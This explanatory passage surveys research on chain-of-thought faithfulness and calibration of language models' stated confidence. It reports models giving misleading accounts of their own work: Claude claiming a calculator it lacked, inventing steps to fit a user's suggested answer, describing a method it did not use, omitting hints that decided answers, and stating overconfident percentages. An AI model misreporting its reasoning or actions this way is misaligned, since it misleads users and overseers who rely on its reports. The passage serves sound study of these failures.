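Someone who only wants the right answer may not need faithful steps, because if valid steps lead all the way to an answer, it is right however the model reached it. But faithfulness matters to anyone who wants to know why an answer is wrong, or whether the model will get a similar problem right. It also matters to readers who take the steps as a sign of care without checking them. A model that writes steps to fit an answer it has already reached can do so for wrong answers as easily as right ones, so the presence of steps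 is no evidence that the answer is right.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. They looked for features, which are patterns in the model's activations that respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9, and mapped how these features influenced one another and the answer. To work out what each feature responded to, they recorded its activity at the equals sign for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

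For 36 + 59, they found two paths running in parallel:

- One path estimated the size of the result. Features for adding something near 57 fed into a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which fed into a feature for sums near 92.
- The other path found the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 9 fed into a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which fed into a feature for sums ending in 5.

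Together, "near 92" and "ends in 5" give 95. The model seems to have memorised the addition table for single digits, as many people do, but it combines the table with a rough estimate instead of adding the digits from right to left.

The researchers then asked Claude for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got there, it said it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens to get 9. Those steps are valid, but the features behind the answer were the same as before, so the explanation described the method taught in school rather than the one the model had used.

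The explanation was partly right, since both methods use the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5. According to the researchers, the mismatch arises because a model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to do them through a separate process that needn't produce the same method.

A further experiment supports their account of the last digit. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active when the model completed a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* and had to work out the year, 1995. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8.

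The tracing captures only part of the model's computation, and the evidence is one model's explanation of one sum. Claude also gave its explanation after the answer, whereas a chain of thought comes before the answer and can affect it.

### Changing the steps to see whether the answer changes

Tracing a computation takes a lot of work and access to the model's activations. A simpler test is to alter the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this in four ways, mostly with a model of 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions:

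- They cut the chain short after each sentence and asked for the answer immediately.
- They replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue from there.
- They replaced the whole chain with dots.
- They had a model reword the chain without seeing the question.

If the answer stays the same when steps are missing or wrong, the model probably didn't depend on them. Lanham and colleagues call such steps post-hoc reasoning, meaning the model wrote them when the answer was already determined.

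In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The right answer is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. The researchers changed 24% to 20% in the chain, and the model continued to 6%, which wasn't one of the options. It then chose 4.67%, so the altered step clearly affected its answer. (The paper describes this as a case of choosing the nearest option, but 7.2% is slightly nearer.)

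How much the steps mattered varied widely. In this selection of results, the last two columns summarise how often the answer changed, wherever in the chain the cut or mistake came. A score of 0 means that it never changed:

| Questions | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps | Effect of cutting the chain | Effect of a planted mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
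| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The written steps changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on the school science questions, which the model could nearly always answer without them. On LogiQA, the steps changed many answers but hardly improved accuracy, so steps can influence an answer without making it more likely to be right.

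Replacing the written steps with dots gave no better accuracy than leaving them out, so the extra tokens alone didn't help. Rewording the steps made little difference to accuracy. Where the steps did improve accuracy, the benefit apparently came from their content.

In the same study, Lanham and colleagues had models of several sizes add 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers of two or three digits each, with and without written steps. The answers with and without steps matched more often in larger models and on easier sums. These results are from 2023, and models have become much better at arithmetic since, so the sums for which steps make no difference are probably longer now.

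Matching answers don't show that the model ignored its written steps, though. A model that gets 264 + 964 right both with and without steps may still use the steps whenever it writes them. The match shows only that the steps weren't necessary. Lanham and colleagues point out that they had no independent view of the model's internal reasoning.

### Results that appear as the model writes them

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, looked inside models for the intermediate results of short calculations. A typical problem was

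A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?

After three worked examples, the model wrote out the solution: B = 2 + 3, B = 5, A = 1 + B, A = 1 + 5, A = 6. Nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters solved these problems with nearly 100% accuracy.

If a model had already worked out A while reading the problem, the steps would be unnecessary. To test this, the researchers trained probes to read the values of A and B at every token and layer. They kept the equations used for training separate from those used for testing, so that the probes couldn't simply memorise results. These are the ranges of the best accuracy that probes reached across the nine models:

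| Value | Before the model starts writing | While it writes the steps |
|---|---|---|
| B, which takes one addition | 29% to 67% | 95% to 100% |
| A, which takes two additions | 18% to 26% | 93% to 100% |

Probes mostly couldn't read the final answer until the model wrote the steps. Each value became readable a few tokens before it appeared in the text. When a problem included an equation the answer didn't need, probes on Qwen2.5-7B read that equation's result with at most 44% accuracy, which suggests that the model doesn't work out every value in advance.

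A probe can find information that a model doesn't use, so Kudo and colleagues also used activation patching. They replaced activations with ones from a problem with different numbers and checked whether the model switched to that problem's answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, it often did when they patched activations at the written steps, but patching those at the original problem statement had little effect. The final answer depended mostly on the latest steps that contained the values it needed. Other models showed broadly the same pattern.

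The researchers conclude that the steps faithfully reflect the computation in this setting. They add that the result might differ for tasks so simple that a model doesn't need steps. Because the three worked examples showed the models exactly which steps to write, the experiment doesn't test how faithful the steps would be if the models chose their own.

A written value could differ from one the model had held earlier. When Llama 3.2 3B gave wrong answers, probes often found the correct value earlier in the chain. The cause is unclear, but the pattern resembles the letter-counting and list-counting errors in which the model had the right number internally but didn't give it as the answer.

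These results are compatible with Claude's misleading account of 36 + 59. Kudo and colleagues show that the model works out B at about the point where it writes "B = 5" and then uses that result to find A, but they don't show how it turns 2 + 3 into 5. A chain can therefore be faithful about the order in which a model reaches its results without showing how it gets from one to the next. Claude's whole computation of 36 + 59 happens within one such step.

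### Steps the model needs

A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of sequential work before it writes the next token. If a calculation needs more, the model has to write down an intermediate result and use it as input. Written steps should therefore be more likely to show how the answer was reached when the model can't reach it without them, because the answer will usually be wrong if the model doesn't use the steps to compute it.

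A model can still do some multi-step calculations in a single pass. The Anthropic researchers also gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", and it correctly continued with 27. Its internal features showed that it had computed 9 and used it in the multiplication without writing it down. The written steps "4 + 5 = 9, 9 × 3 = 27" would have described this calculation fairly well, but the model didn't need them to reach 27.

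Kudo and colleagues describe a related 2025 experiment by Cox. On some tasks, such as judging whether a statement about sport is plausible, a probe could predict the model's final answer before the model had written any reasoning, but it performed poorly on a logical deduction task that involved working through several conditions.

For a one-step sum, a reader can learn little from the written working about how the model found the answer. A modern model can usually add two small numbers directly, and it may write the school method because that is how people explain addition. The working is still worth checking as mathematics, but if the answer is wrong, the model's own computation may have gone wrong at a different point from the written method.

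Letter counting is a less clear case. Models need written steps more for this task, but the number a model gives after spelling out a word could still come from an earlier answer in the conversation or from a tendency to give a particular number.

A running count leaves less room for this:

s, e (1), v, e (2), n, t, e (3), e (4), n

In this format, each number follows from the one before it and the next letter, and the answer only has to repeat the last number. A reader can also see where a mistake occurs. The steps still might not show how the model reached its answer, because it could write the running count to arrive at a number it had already chosen. A researcher could test for this by changing one of the numbers in brackets and checking whether the final answer changes.

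### When the model can't carry out the steps

When a problem requires a step that a model can't perform, the model may write down a result without computing it. Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't compute directly. Claude wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had no access to one, and gave a value. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation and concluded that Claude was apparently guessing. Their method captures only part of the computation, so they couldn't rule out that it had missed something, such as a bias toward digits that are common in cosines.

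In another version, the researchers told Claude that the user had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the result would be 4 only if the cosine was 0.8. Claude gave the cosine as 0.8. The tracing showed that it had worked backwards, dividing the suggested answer by 5. When the researchers suppressed the features involved in this division, Claude became less likely to write 0.8.

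The researchers also varied the suggested answer. On the cosine problem, which Claude couldn't calculate, it made up a step, and its working consistently led to whatever number the user had suggested. On an easier problem that required the square root of 0.64, which it could calculate, its steps were faithful. It found the square root of 64 correctly every time and reached the right answer regardless of the suggestion, though it sometimes second-guessed itself.

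A reader could catch the false cosine by recalculating it, but could not tell from the steps that the user's number had determined it. To measure how often a chain of thought leaves out this kind of influence, researchers add a hint that points to a particular answer and look at cases where the model gives that answer only because of the hint. Kudo and colleagues explain that the chain of thought in such a case counts as faithful if it mentions the hint.

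In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether reasoning models' written steps mention a hint that influenced their answer to a multiple-choice question. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The percentages cover only answers that the hint influenced, so they don't measure how often reasoning is unfaithful overall. They do show that a long chain of thought can leave out something that decided the answer.

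### What training on final answers does to the steps

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning on final answers makes the written steps more important to the answer, as it might if better reasoning earns more reward. They trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on each of 40 kinds of puzzle, including letter counting, number sorting and simple equations, and measured its chains of thought before and after training.

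Their main measure, the causal importance of reasoning, extends the cutting test. Suppose a chain has T tokens. Let pₖ be the probability that the model assigns to its final answer after only the first k tokens, and let p_T be the probability after the whole chain. Then

importance = (1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

JS stands for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are and is zero when they are equal. If the model gives its answer a 95% probability throughout the chain, the importance is 0. If the probability is 5% for the first half of the chain and 95% for the second half, the importance is about 0.36 bits.

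Training improved accuracy, but the steps became less important in 19 of the 40 tasks. By the end of training, their importance was below 0.1 in 18 tasks, so the model had practically settled on its answer before it wrote any reasoning. Letter counting was one of the 40 tasks, but these totals don't show whether its steps became more or less important.

The researchers also measured whether the steps were clear enough to lead another model to the answer. They removed the answer from each chain and gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the original question and once without it. If GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer both times, the steps counted as sufficient. Sufficiency fell in 17 tasks.

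The best evidence that some of the steps were unnecessary is a comparison with models trained to answer directly. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, the models trained without reasoning did about as well, with accuracy about 5 percentage points higher on average. On tasks where at least one measure was high, the models trained with reasoning were about 18 points more accurate. In an extreme case, on a number puzzle called Futoshiki, Llama 3.2 3B ended up writing "reasoning process here", a placeholder it had copied from its instructions.

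On hard competition mathematics, training raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 11% to 56% and the importance of its steps from 0.23 to 0.51. Across the 40 puzzles, too, both measures improved reliably only where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. This fits the idea that models rely on steps when they need them, although larger gains in accuracy didn't generally come with larger gains in importance.

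Steps can be important to the answer without being valid. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, after training, a model calculates the area between the lines y = |x| and y = 3 − |x|. It describes a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, which has an area of 4.5. The region is actually a square with diagonals of length 3, whose area is also 4.5. A reader who checked only the answer would miss the error in the geometry.

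Yu and colleagues found two ways to make the steps matter more. For eight tasks with very low scores, they first trained the model on reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini, without the final answers, and then rewarded right answers as before. With 64 examples, the importance of the steps ended at about 0.4, compared with about 0.05 with none, and accuracy also rose. The second method added one of the two measures to the reward. This generally improved both measures and kept accuracy about the same, but didn't reliably help on tasks the model could hardly do.

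All the trained models had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, so these figures don't describe frontier reasoning models. But they show that high accuracy after this kind of training doesn't establish that a model uses its written steps, so a developer would have to measure that separately.

### "Slip of the tongue" and "I double-checked"

When a user points out a mistake, a model may reply that it was a slip of the tongue or that it forgot to carry a digit. The model writes this explanation after the error, and like Claude's account of 36 + 59, the explanation may not match how the model computed its answer. People often explain their mistakes this way, so a model can learn the phrases from its training text without learning to identify what went wrong in its own computation.

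The explanation could still be true. In people, a slip of the tongue means knowing the right word and saying another. A model does something loosely similar when it gives the wrong count even though a probe can read the right one inside it. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues found that models can also draw on some stored information about their earlier answers when stating their confidence. But neither finding shows that a model uses such information when it explains an error.

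Some explanations of a wrong answer can be tested. For example, if the error was a random slip, the model should usually get the question right in fresh attempts. Qwen 2.5 32B counts eleven items as twelve nearly every time, so a random slip doesn't explain that error.

The explanation "I forgot to carry the 1" is more specific, and a user can check it against the wrong answer. In the invented multiplication at the start of this section, adding 10,160 and 254 without carrying from the tens to the hundreds gives 10,314, so the explanation fits. But other mistakes could produce the same number, including a faulty estimate in the kind of addition that Claude did without carrying at all. A model that is shown the right answer could also work out which missed carry would explain the difference, just as Claude worked backwards from the suggested 4.

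Statements such as "I double-checked" or "I used a calculator" are different because they report an action. Written working or a record of tool use can support them. Sometimes the model's setup rules them out, as it did when Claude said it had used a calculator. In Huang and Zhang's experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 said it would "recalculate more carefully" but showed no working.

General tests of truthfulness don't necessarily measure how often a model falsely says that it has calculated or checked something. OpenAI found that its reasoning model o3 made more claims overall than the earlier o1 in a test about people, and therefore more accurate claims as well as more false ones. That test compared the models' statements with public facts. To measure false claims of calculating or checking, researchers would have to compare a model's statements with a log of what it actually did.

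## Whether stated confidence tracks accuracy

Unlike "I double-checked", which describes what a model did, "I'm 95% sure" describes how likely its answer is to be right. Testing this takes a large number of answers given with 95% confidence, about 95% of which should be right if the stated confidence is accurate.

### Two kinds of confidence

A language model's confidence can mean either the probability it assigns to the tokens of its answer, such as the 60% for "three" in the invented example about "seventeen", or the confidence it states when asked. The model generates the stated confidence as more text, one token at a time, so it need not match the probability. In the example, the model could write "99%" instead of "60%".

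Studies disagree about whether a model's stated confidence is higher than its token probability. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), stated confidence averaged 25 to 60 percentage points higher on the same questions. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that token probability tended to be higher for GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models. Those models reasoned before they answered, which may explain the difference, since the answer's token then only repeats a conclusion they have already written.

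Token probabilities can also be misleading when a model answers without reasoning first. For example, Qwen 2.5 32B strongly favoured "12" when counting lists of eleven items. Most people who use a chatbot never see these probabilities, so they can rely only on its stated confidence.

### Overconfidence and calibration error

The simplest measure compares two averages:

overconfidence = mean confidence − accuracy

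A negative result means that the model is underconfident. This measure can hide errors, because too much confidence in some answers can cancel out too little in others. Expected calibration error, or ECE, prevents this. It sorts the answers into bands by stated confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, ignores whether the gap is positive or negative, and averages the gaps. If band m holds nₘ of the N answers, then

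ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here are invented results for a model that counted the letters in 100 words:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 15 points too high |
| 80% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 10 points too high |
| 50% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 20 points too low |

The mean confidence is 0.6 × 95 + 0.2 × 80 + 0.2 × 50 = 83%, and 76 of the 100 answers are right, so overconfidence is 7 points. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the three confidence levels, weighted by each level's share of the answers. Here it is 0.6 × 15 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 15 points.

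### Calibrated but uninformative

Suppose the model had stated 76% confidence for each of the 100 words. Its overconfidence and its ECE would both be zero, so it would count as perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not show which 24 answers were wrong. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) use this case in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* to separate calibration from discrimination, which is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

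AUROC, the score given earlier for probes, measures discrimination as the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. The 76 right and 24 wrong answers in the table form 1,824 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 660 of them and the same confidence in 744, so the AUROC is (660 + 372) / 1,824 = 0.57, only slightly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

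| Invented model, with 76 of 100 answers right | Overconfidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model in the table above | 7 points | 15 points | 0.57 |
| States 76% for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| States 95% for right answers and 85% for wrong ones | 16.6 points | 24.2 points | 1 |

The last model has the worst calibration but is by far the most useful, because a user who noticed the pattern could reject every answer below 90% and be left with only correct ones. Users can learn to discount exaggerated percentages, but no adjustment helps if right and wrong answers get the same confidence.

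### Hard questions and easy ones

Michael and colleagues measured the stated confidence of eleven models released between 2024 and 2025, following a plan they had registered in advance. They used six sets of questions. Averaging the results of the eleven models gives:

| Question set | Task | Accuracy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR | Logic problems from a law school entrance test | 59% | 84% |
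| HaluEval | Rating ready-made answers, about half of them false | 52% | 69% |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% |
| LifeEval | Estimating a person's age at death | 53% | 61% |
| SciQ | Multiple-choice science | 96% | 91% |
| SAT-EN | Questions about a reading passage | 94% | 82% |

Overconfidence was largest on the logic problems, at about 25 points. On the two easiest sets, the models were underconfident by 5 and 12 points. Psychologists have long observed this pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. One explanation is that accuracy falls more than confidence when questions get harder and rises more than confidence when they get easier.

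Over all the questions, the researchers report 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. (Weighting their results for each set by its number of questions gives about 81% and 72%, also a 9-point gap.) These averages depend heavily on the mix of questions, and the models would have appeared underconfident on a test made up of easy ones.

On the logic problems, DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o3 and two Gemini 2.5 models got 95% to 97% right. The other seven models got 29% to 45% right but stated 64% to 90% confidence. The study classed two of those seven, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, as reasoning models, so that label alone doesn't guarantee good calibration.

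The best result for reasoning models comes from LifeEval, a test the researchers designed. A model is given the sex and current age of an American, estimates the person's age at death, and gives the probability that the estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables supply the real probability. For a margin of one year, the average stated probability was 34.2%, while the real figure was 9.6%. For 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%.

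Stated confidence correlated with the real probability of being right at 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the other six. This comparison appears to cover only LifeEval, where the difficulty is clear from the question. A model can do well by stating more confidence for a 20-year margin than for a one-year margin, without detecting any of its own errors.

Some models may also have memorised the life tables, but memorisation can't explain all of the reasoning models' advantage. Another language model classified about 71% of the LifeEval replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 50% of those from o3, as clearly using specific values from the tables. The share was under 1% for the two Claude reasoning models, yet they adjusted to difficulty better than most of the others. When a question became 10 points harder, their overconfidence rose by about 2 to 3 points, compared with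 an average of 7 for the non-reasoning models.

### The same confidence on different tests

Calibration results depend heavily on the test, as those for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, show. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested models from six companies on 41 questions about an invented collection of financial documents, asking each question three times. The models searched the files with software tools, combined what they found, and stated a confidence from 0 to 100.

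When GPT-5.6 Sol had only the relevant documents, it gave a confidence of at least 90 for all 123 of its answers. Its average confidence was 98.5, and 82.9% of the answers were right. After Sánchez mixed in irrelevant documents, the answers with a confidence of at least 90 had an average confidence of 98.4, and 81.4% of them were right. A user who trusted only answers with a confidence of 90 or more would have accepted every answer in the first condition, including the wrong ones.

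GPT-5.6 Sol stated nearly the same confidence on a simpler quiz about reading charts as it did on the documents, but it was right much less often on the documents. On the quiz, it stated an average confidence of 97.9 and was right 97.1% of the time, so it would seem almost perfectly calibrated from the quiz alone.

Anthropic's Fable 5 varied its confidence more. Given only the relevant documents, it was right on 95% of its 97 answers with a confidence of 90 or more, and on 65% of its 20 answers with a confidence between 80 and 89. Sorting all its answers into the four bands that Sánchez used gives an AUROC of about 0.72. It was underconfident on the charts, stating a confidence of 89.3 and getting 97.1% right.

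The grading program rejected some correct answers because of their format, such as "$8.4M" where it expected "$8.4 million", so the overconfidence on documents may be smaller than it looks. The task also involves searching, reading and combining evidence, so the results are a poor guide to how confident either model would be in a letter count.

The gap was far larger when a model had to forecast its success before trying. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose unsolved geometry problems that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. On the 87 problems that remained after an audit, its average forecast was 61.7%, but it settled 10.3%. The forecasts were very poorly calibrated, though the model tended to give higher probabilities to the problems it went on to settle. Choosing problems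 by the model's own forecast favours those it overestimated, which inflates the gap.

### Longer reasoning and self-examination

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025 on five sets of questions, mostly about facts and science. The models were typically overconfident, often stating more than 85% confidence in wrong answers.

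For two of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, the researchers also varied the amount of reasoning. According to the study's summary, deeper reasoning makes models more overconfident, but the detailed results are more mixed. On average, more reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. On GPQA, the expert-level science test, accuracy rose by 10.8% and ECE fell by 5.5%. The overconfidence appeared on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, where accuracy hardly rose but ECE increased considerably. The reason may be that reasoning makes a guess seem better supported without supplying the missing fact.

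Mei and colleagues then tested self-examination by giving a model's earlier reasoning to a fresh session, which had to state its confidence in the answer without changing the answer. In one case, a model had guessed with 75% confidence that Jasper Johns commissioned a work from Richard Serra in 1961, when the right year was 1969. When prompted to find flaws, the model identified its reliance on vague biographical guesses and lowered its confidence to 20%.

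A neutral request to reconsider slightly raised the average ECE, while requests to look for flaws lowered it. Self-examination improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but worsened that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A request to find flaws may just make a model less confident in all its answers. If the model was overconfident on hard questions, this would lower ECE even if right and wrong answers lost confidence equally. Consistent with this explanation, the most critical request slightly raised ECE on an easier set of questions. The study measured only calibration, not AUROC, which would show whether the model had become better at recognising its errors.

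Models' stated confidence also depends on who appears to have written the answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models were consistently more confident in an answer that appeared as their own than in one that appeared as the user's. For one cluster of wrong answers, they stated close to 0% confidence when the answer appeared as the user's and up to 60% when it appeared as their own. Tsui similarly found that models corrected planted errors more readily when the errors appeared in a user's message. Pasting an answer into a new chat as someone else's work might therefore give a more accurate rating, but the lower ratings would be useful only if confidence fell more for wrong answers than for right ones.

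### Why models overstate their confidence

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because developers reward guessing. Most widely used tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so guessing is never worse, even when p is tiny.

DeepSeek-V3 gave ten wrong counts of the D's in DEEPSEEK. The question asked for the number "if you know", so the model could have declined to answer.

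The proposed remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs k points, the expected score from guessing is

p − k(1 − p)

which is above zero only if p is greater than k / (1 + k). With a penalty of 3 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues want tests to state this threshold in the question, so that the model has the information it needs to decide.

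This explains why models answer when they should abstain, but it doesn't fully explain why they state 95% confidence. Ordinary tests don't score stated confidence, so a model that guesses would get the same score whether it stated 30% or 95%. Michael and colleagues suggest another cause. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies, so if people prefer replies that sound confident, this training encourages models to sound confident.

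The form of the question also matters. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave Qwen3-4B short puzzles about hidden objects. For example, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, and it isn't in the white one. Is it in the blue one? The right response is that it might be. In 300 puzzles like this, the model wrongly expressed certainty in

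- 14% of cases when it completed a sentence in words, such as "It might be" or "It is"
- 27% when it could answer "I don't know"
- 80% when it rated its confidence from 1 to 5, where only a 5 counted as certain

The researchers looked for the cause in the model's activations. The model seemed to express certainty by default, while its expressions of doubt depended on a small set of features. When the researchers suppressed 20 of these features, the model stopped expressing doubt altogether. Strengthening them corrected nearly all the errors the researchers tried to repair in the sentence version, and 30 of 82 in the "I don't know" version. With the numerical scale, it corrected only one of 241, because the model already gave the token "5" a probability of about 95%.

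The three versions used different instructions, so the percentages don't isolate the effect of using numbers. The results also come from one small model with reasoning turned off. Confidence expressed in words isn't necessarily reliable either. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that, on a general knowledge test, 15% of the replies in which GPT-4o expressed strong certainty were wrong. GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate when it sounded sure than when it hedged, and the Llama 3.1 models were no more accurate.

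### Training models to state better confidence

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans made an early attempt to train a model to state accurate confidence. They trained GPT-3 to give a confidence with each answer to arithmetic problems, using its average accuracy on that type of problem as the target. GPT-3 became well calibrated on problems like those in its training and moderately calibrated on other kinds of arithmetic. But every problem of one type had the same target, so the training mainly taught the model which types were hard for it, rather than how to notice that a particular sum was wrong.

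More recent methods use reinforcement learning. One of them, described by Wang, Luo and colleagues, gives each reply the reward

z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. A wrong answer with 95% confidence scores −0.90, while a wrong answer with 20% confidence scores −0.04. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected penalty is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c², which is smallest when c equals p. The model therefore earns the most by stating its true chance of being right.

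In practice, that point is hard to reach through this training. Before it began, the three models studied stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their replies, and they favoured a few high values even when their answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model writes, so if a model almost never writes "40%", the training has few chances to reward it for doing so.

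Wang and colleagues therefore added a stage of ordinary training beforehand. They sampled 50 replies to each question and set the target for each reply halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and the reply's own result, 1 or 0. If 30 of the 50 were right, a right reply got a target of 80% and a wrong one 30%. The researchers also made sure that low and high targets appeared equally often. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over eight sets of maths problems and eight sets of other questions, mostly trivia and reading:

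| Training | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | ECE, other | AUROC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 34.4 | 0.72 | 46.9 | 0.66 |
| Reward for right answers only | 31.5 | 0.73 | 51.5 | 0.64 |
| Reward for right answers and confidence | 14.5 | 0.82 | 31.2 | 0.69 |
| Confidence examples only | 14.2 | 0.80 | 25.5 | 0.61 |
| Confidence examples, then the combined reward | 8.6 | 0.86 | 18.2 | 0.71 |

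Rewarding only right answers did little for calibration on maths and made it worse elsewhere. The combined reward helped much more. The researchers say, based on measurements during training, that it failed to improve discrimination, but in this comparison AUROC on maths rose from 0.72 to 0.82. Both measures are necessary because, on the non-maths questions, the confidence examples alone nearly halved the ECE but made the model worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

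Even the best version did less well outside maths, the subject it was trained on. Without the extra stage, the model trained with the reward adjusted its confidence too little for difficulty. Between an easier and a harder set of maths problems, its accuracy fell by 39.1% but its mean confidence fell by only 9.7%.

Training can also fail. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports an experiment on Gemma 3 4B whose methods and success criteria the researcher had registered in advance. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and its target confidence for each question depended on how many answers were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. As planned, the researcher excluded every question whose most common answer was wrong, to avoid teaching the model wrong answers. That left 1,107 questions, nearly all with a target of 95%, so the model saw almost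 no examples of low confidence. On new questions, AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%.

The researcher then put the excluded questions back, which wasn't part of the registered plan. This raised AUROC to 0.774, while a control with shuffled targets stayed at 0.501. The model now stated a confidence of either 5% or 95% for nearly every answer. Answers with 95% confidence were right 77% of the time, and those with 5% were right 22% of the time. The stated confidence is useful for deciding which answers to check, but the percentages still can't be taken literally. Accuracy was also a substantial 7.5 points lower than before the training.

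The confidence targets in this experiment depended on how many of the ten answers were right, which requires an answer key. Using only agreement among the answers would have been risky, because it would teach a model to state 95% confidence in any error it repeated in all ten attempts.

### What a test on letter counts would need

None of the recent studies tested stated confidence on letter counts or spelling. The hard-easy effect suggests models would be underconfident on short words and overconfident on long ones. But a letter count can look easy and still go wrong, so a model may not treat a long word like "seventeen" as hard.

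A good experiment would be easy to run. A program could generate thousands of random strings with the correct letter counts, and the model would state its confidence with each answer. Researchers should calculate AUROC separately for strings of the same length with the same number of repeated letters. Otherwise, a model could score well by stating less confidence for longer strings. They should also separate errors that change between attempts from errors the model repeats every time, because users who ask again would get the same wrong answer, with only the stated confidence to warn them.

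## Checks that bring in something new

A model that makes the same mistake on every attempt will usually miss it when checking its own answer. A check helps most when whatever made the answer wrong doesn't also make the check more likely to approve it.

Suppose a model gets 50 of 1,000 answers wrong. An independent check that misses 10% of errors would leave 5 undetected, while a check that shares the cause of the errors and misses 70% of them would leave 35. Adding a second independent check that also misses 10% to the first would leave one undetected error in every 2,000 answers, but a second check with the same weakness as the first would catch almost none of the errors the first one missed.

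The miss rate has to be measured on the model's own errors. In the four-digit multiplication experiment described earlier, Gemma 3 missed 17% of planted errors and 80% of its own. If 5% of answers were wrong, the first rate would leave undetected errors in 0.85% of all answers, and the second in 4%.

### Another route to the same answer

The cheapest way to gain some independence is to have the model do the task differently the second time. Here is how several tests deal with GPT-5.2's wrong answer of 10,314 for 127 × 82:

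| Test | What a correct product should give | What 10,314 gives | Error caught? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last digit | 4, since 7 × 2 = 14 | 4 | No |
| Rough size | About 130 × 80 = 10,400 | 10,314 | No |
| Remainder on division by 9 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Remainder on division by 11 | 6 × 5 = 30, which leaves 8 | 7 | Yes |
| Division by 82 | 127 exactly | 125, remainder 64 | Yes |
| 130 × 82 − 3 × 82 | 10,660 − 246 = 10,414 | 10,314 | Yes |

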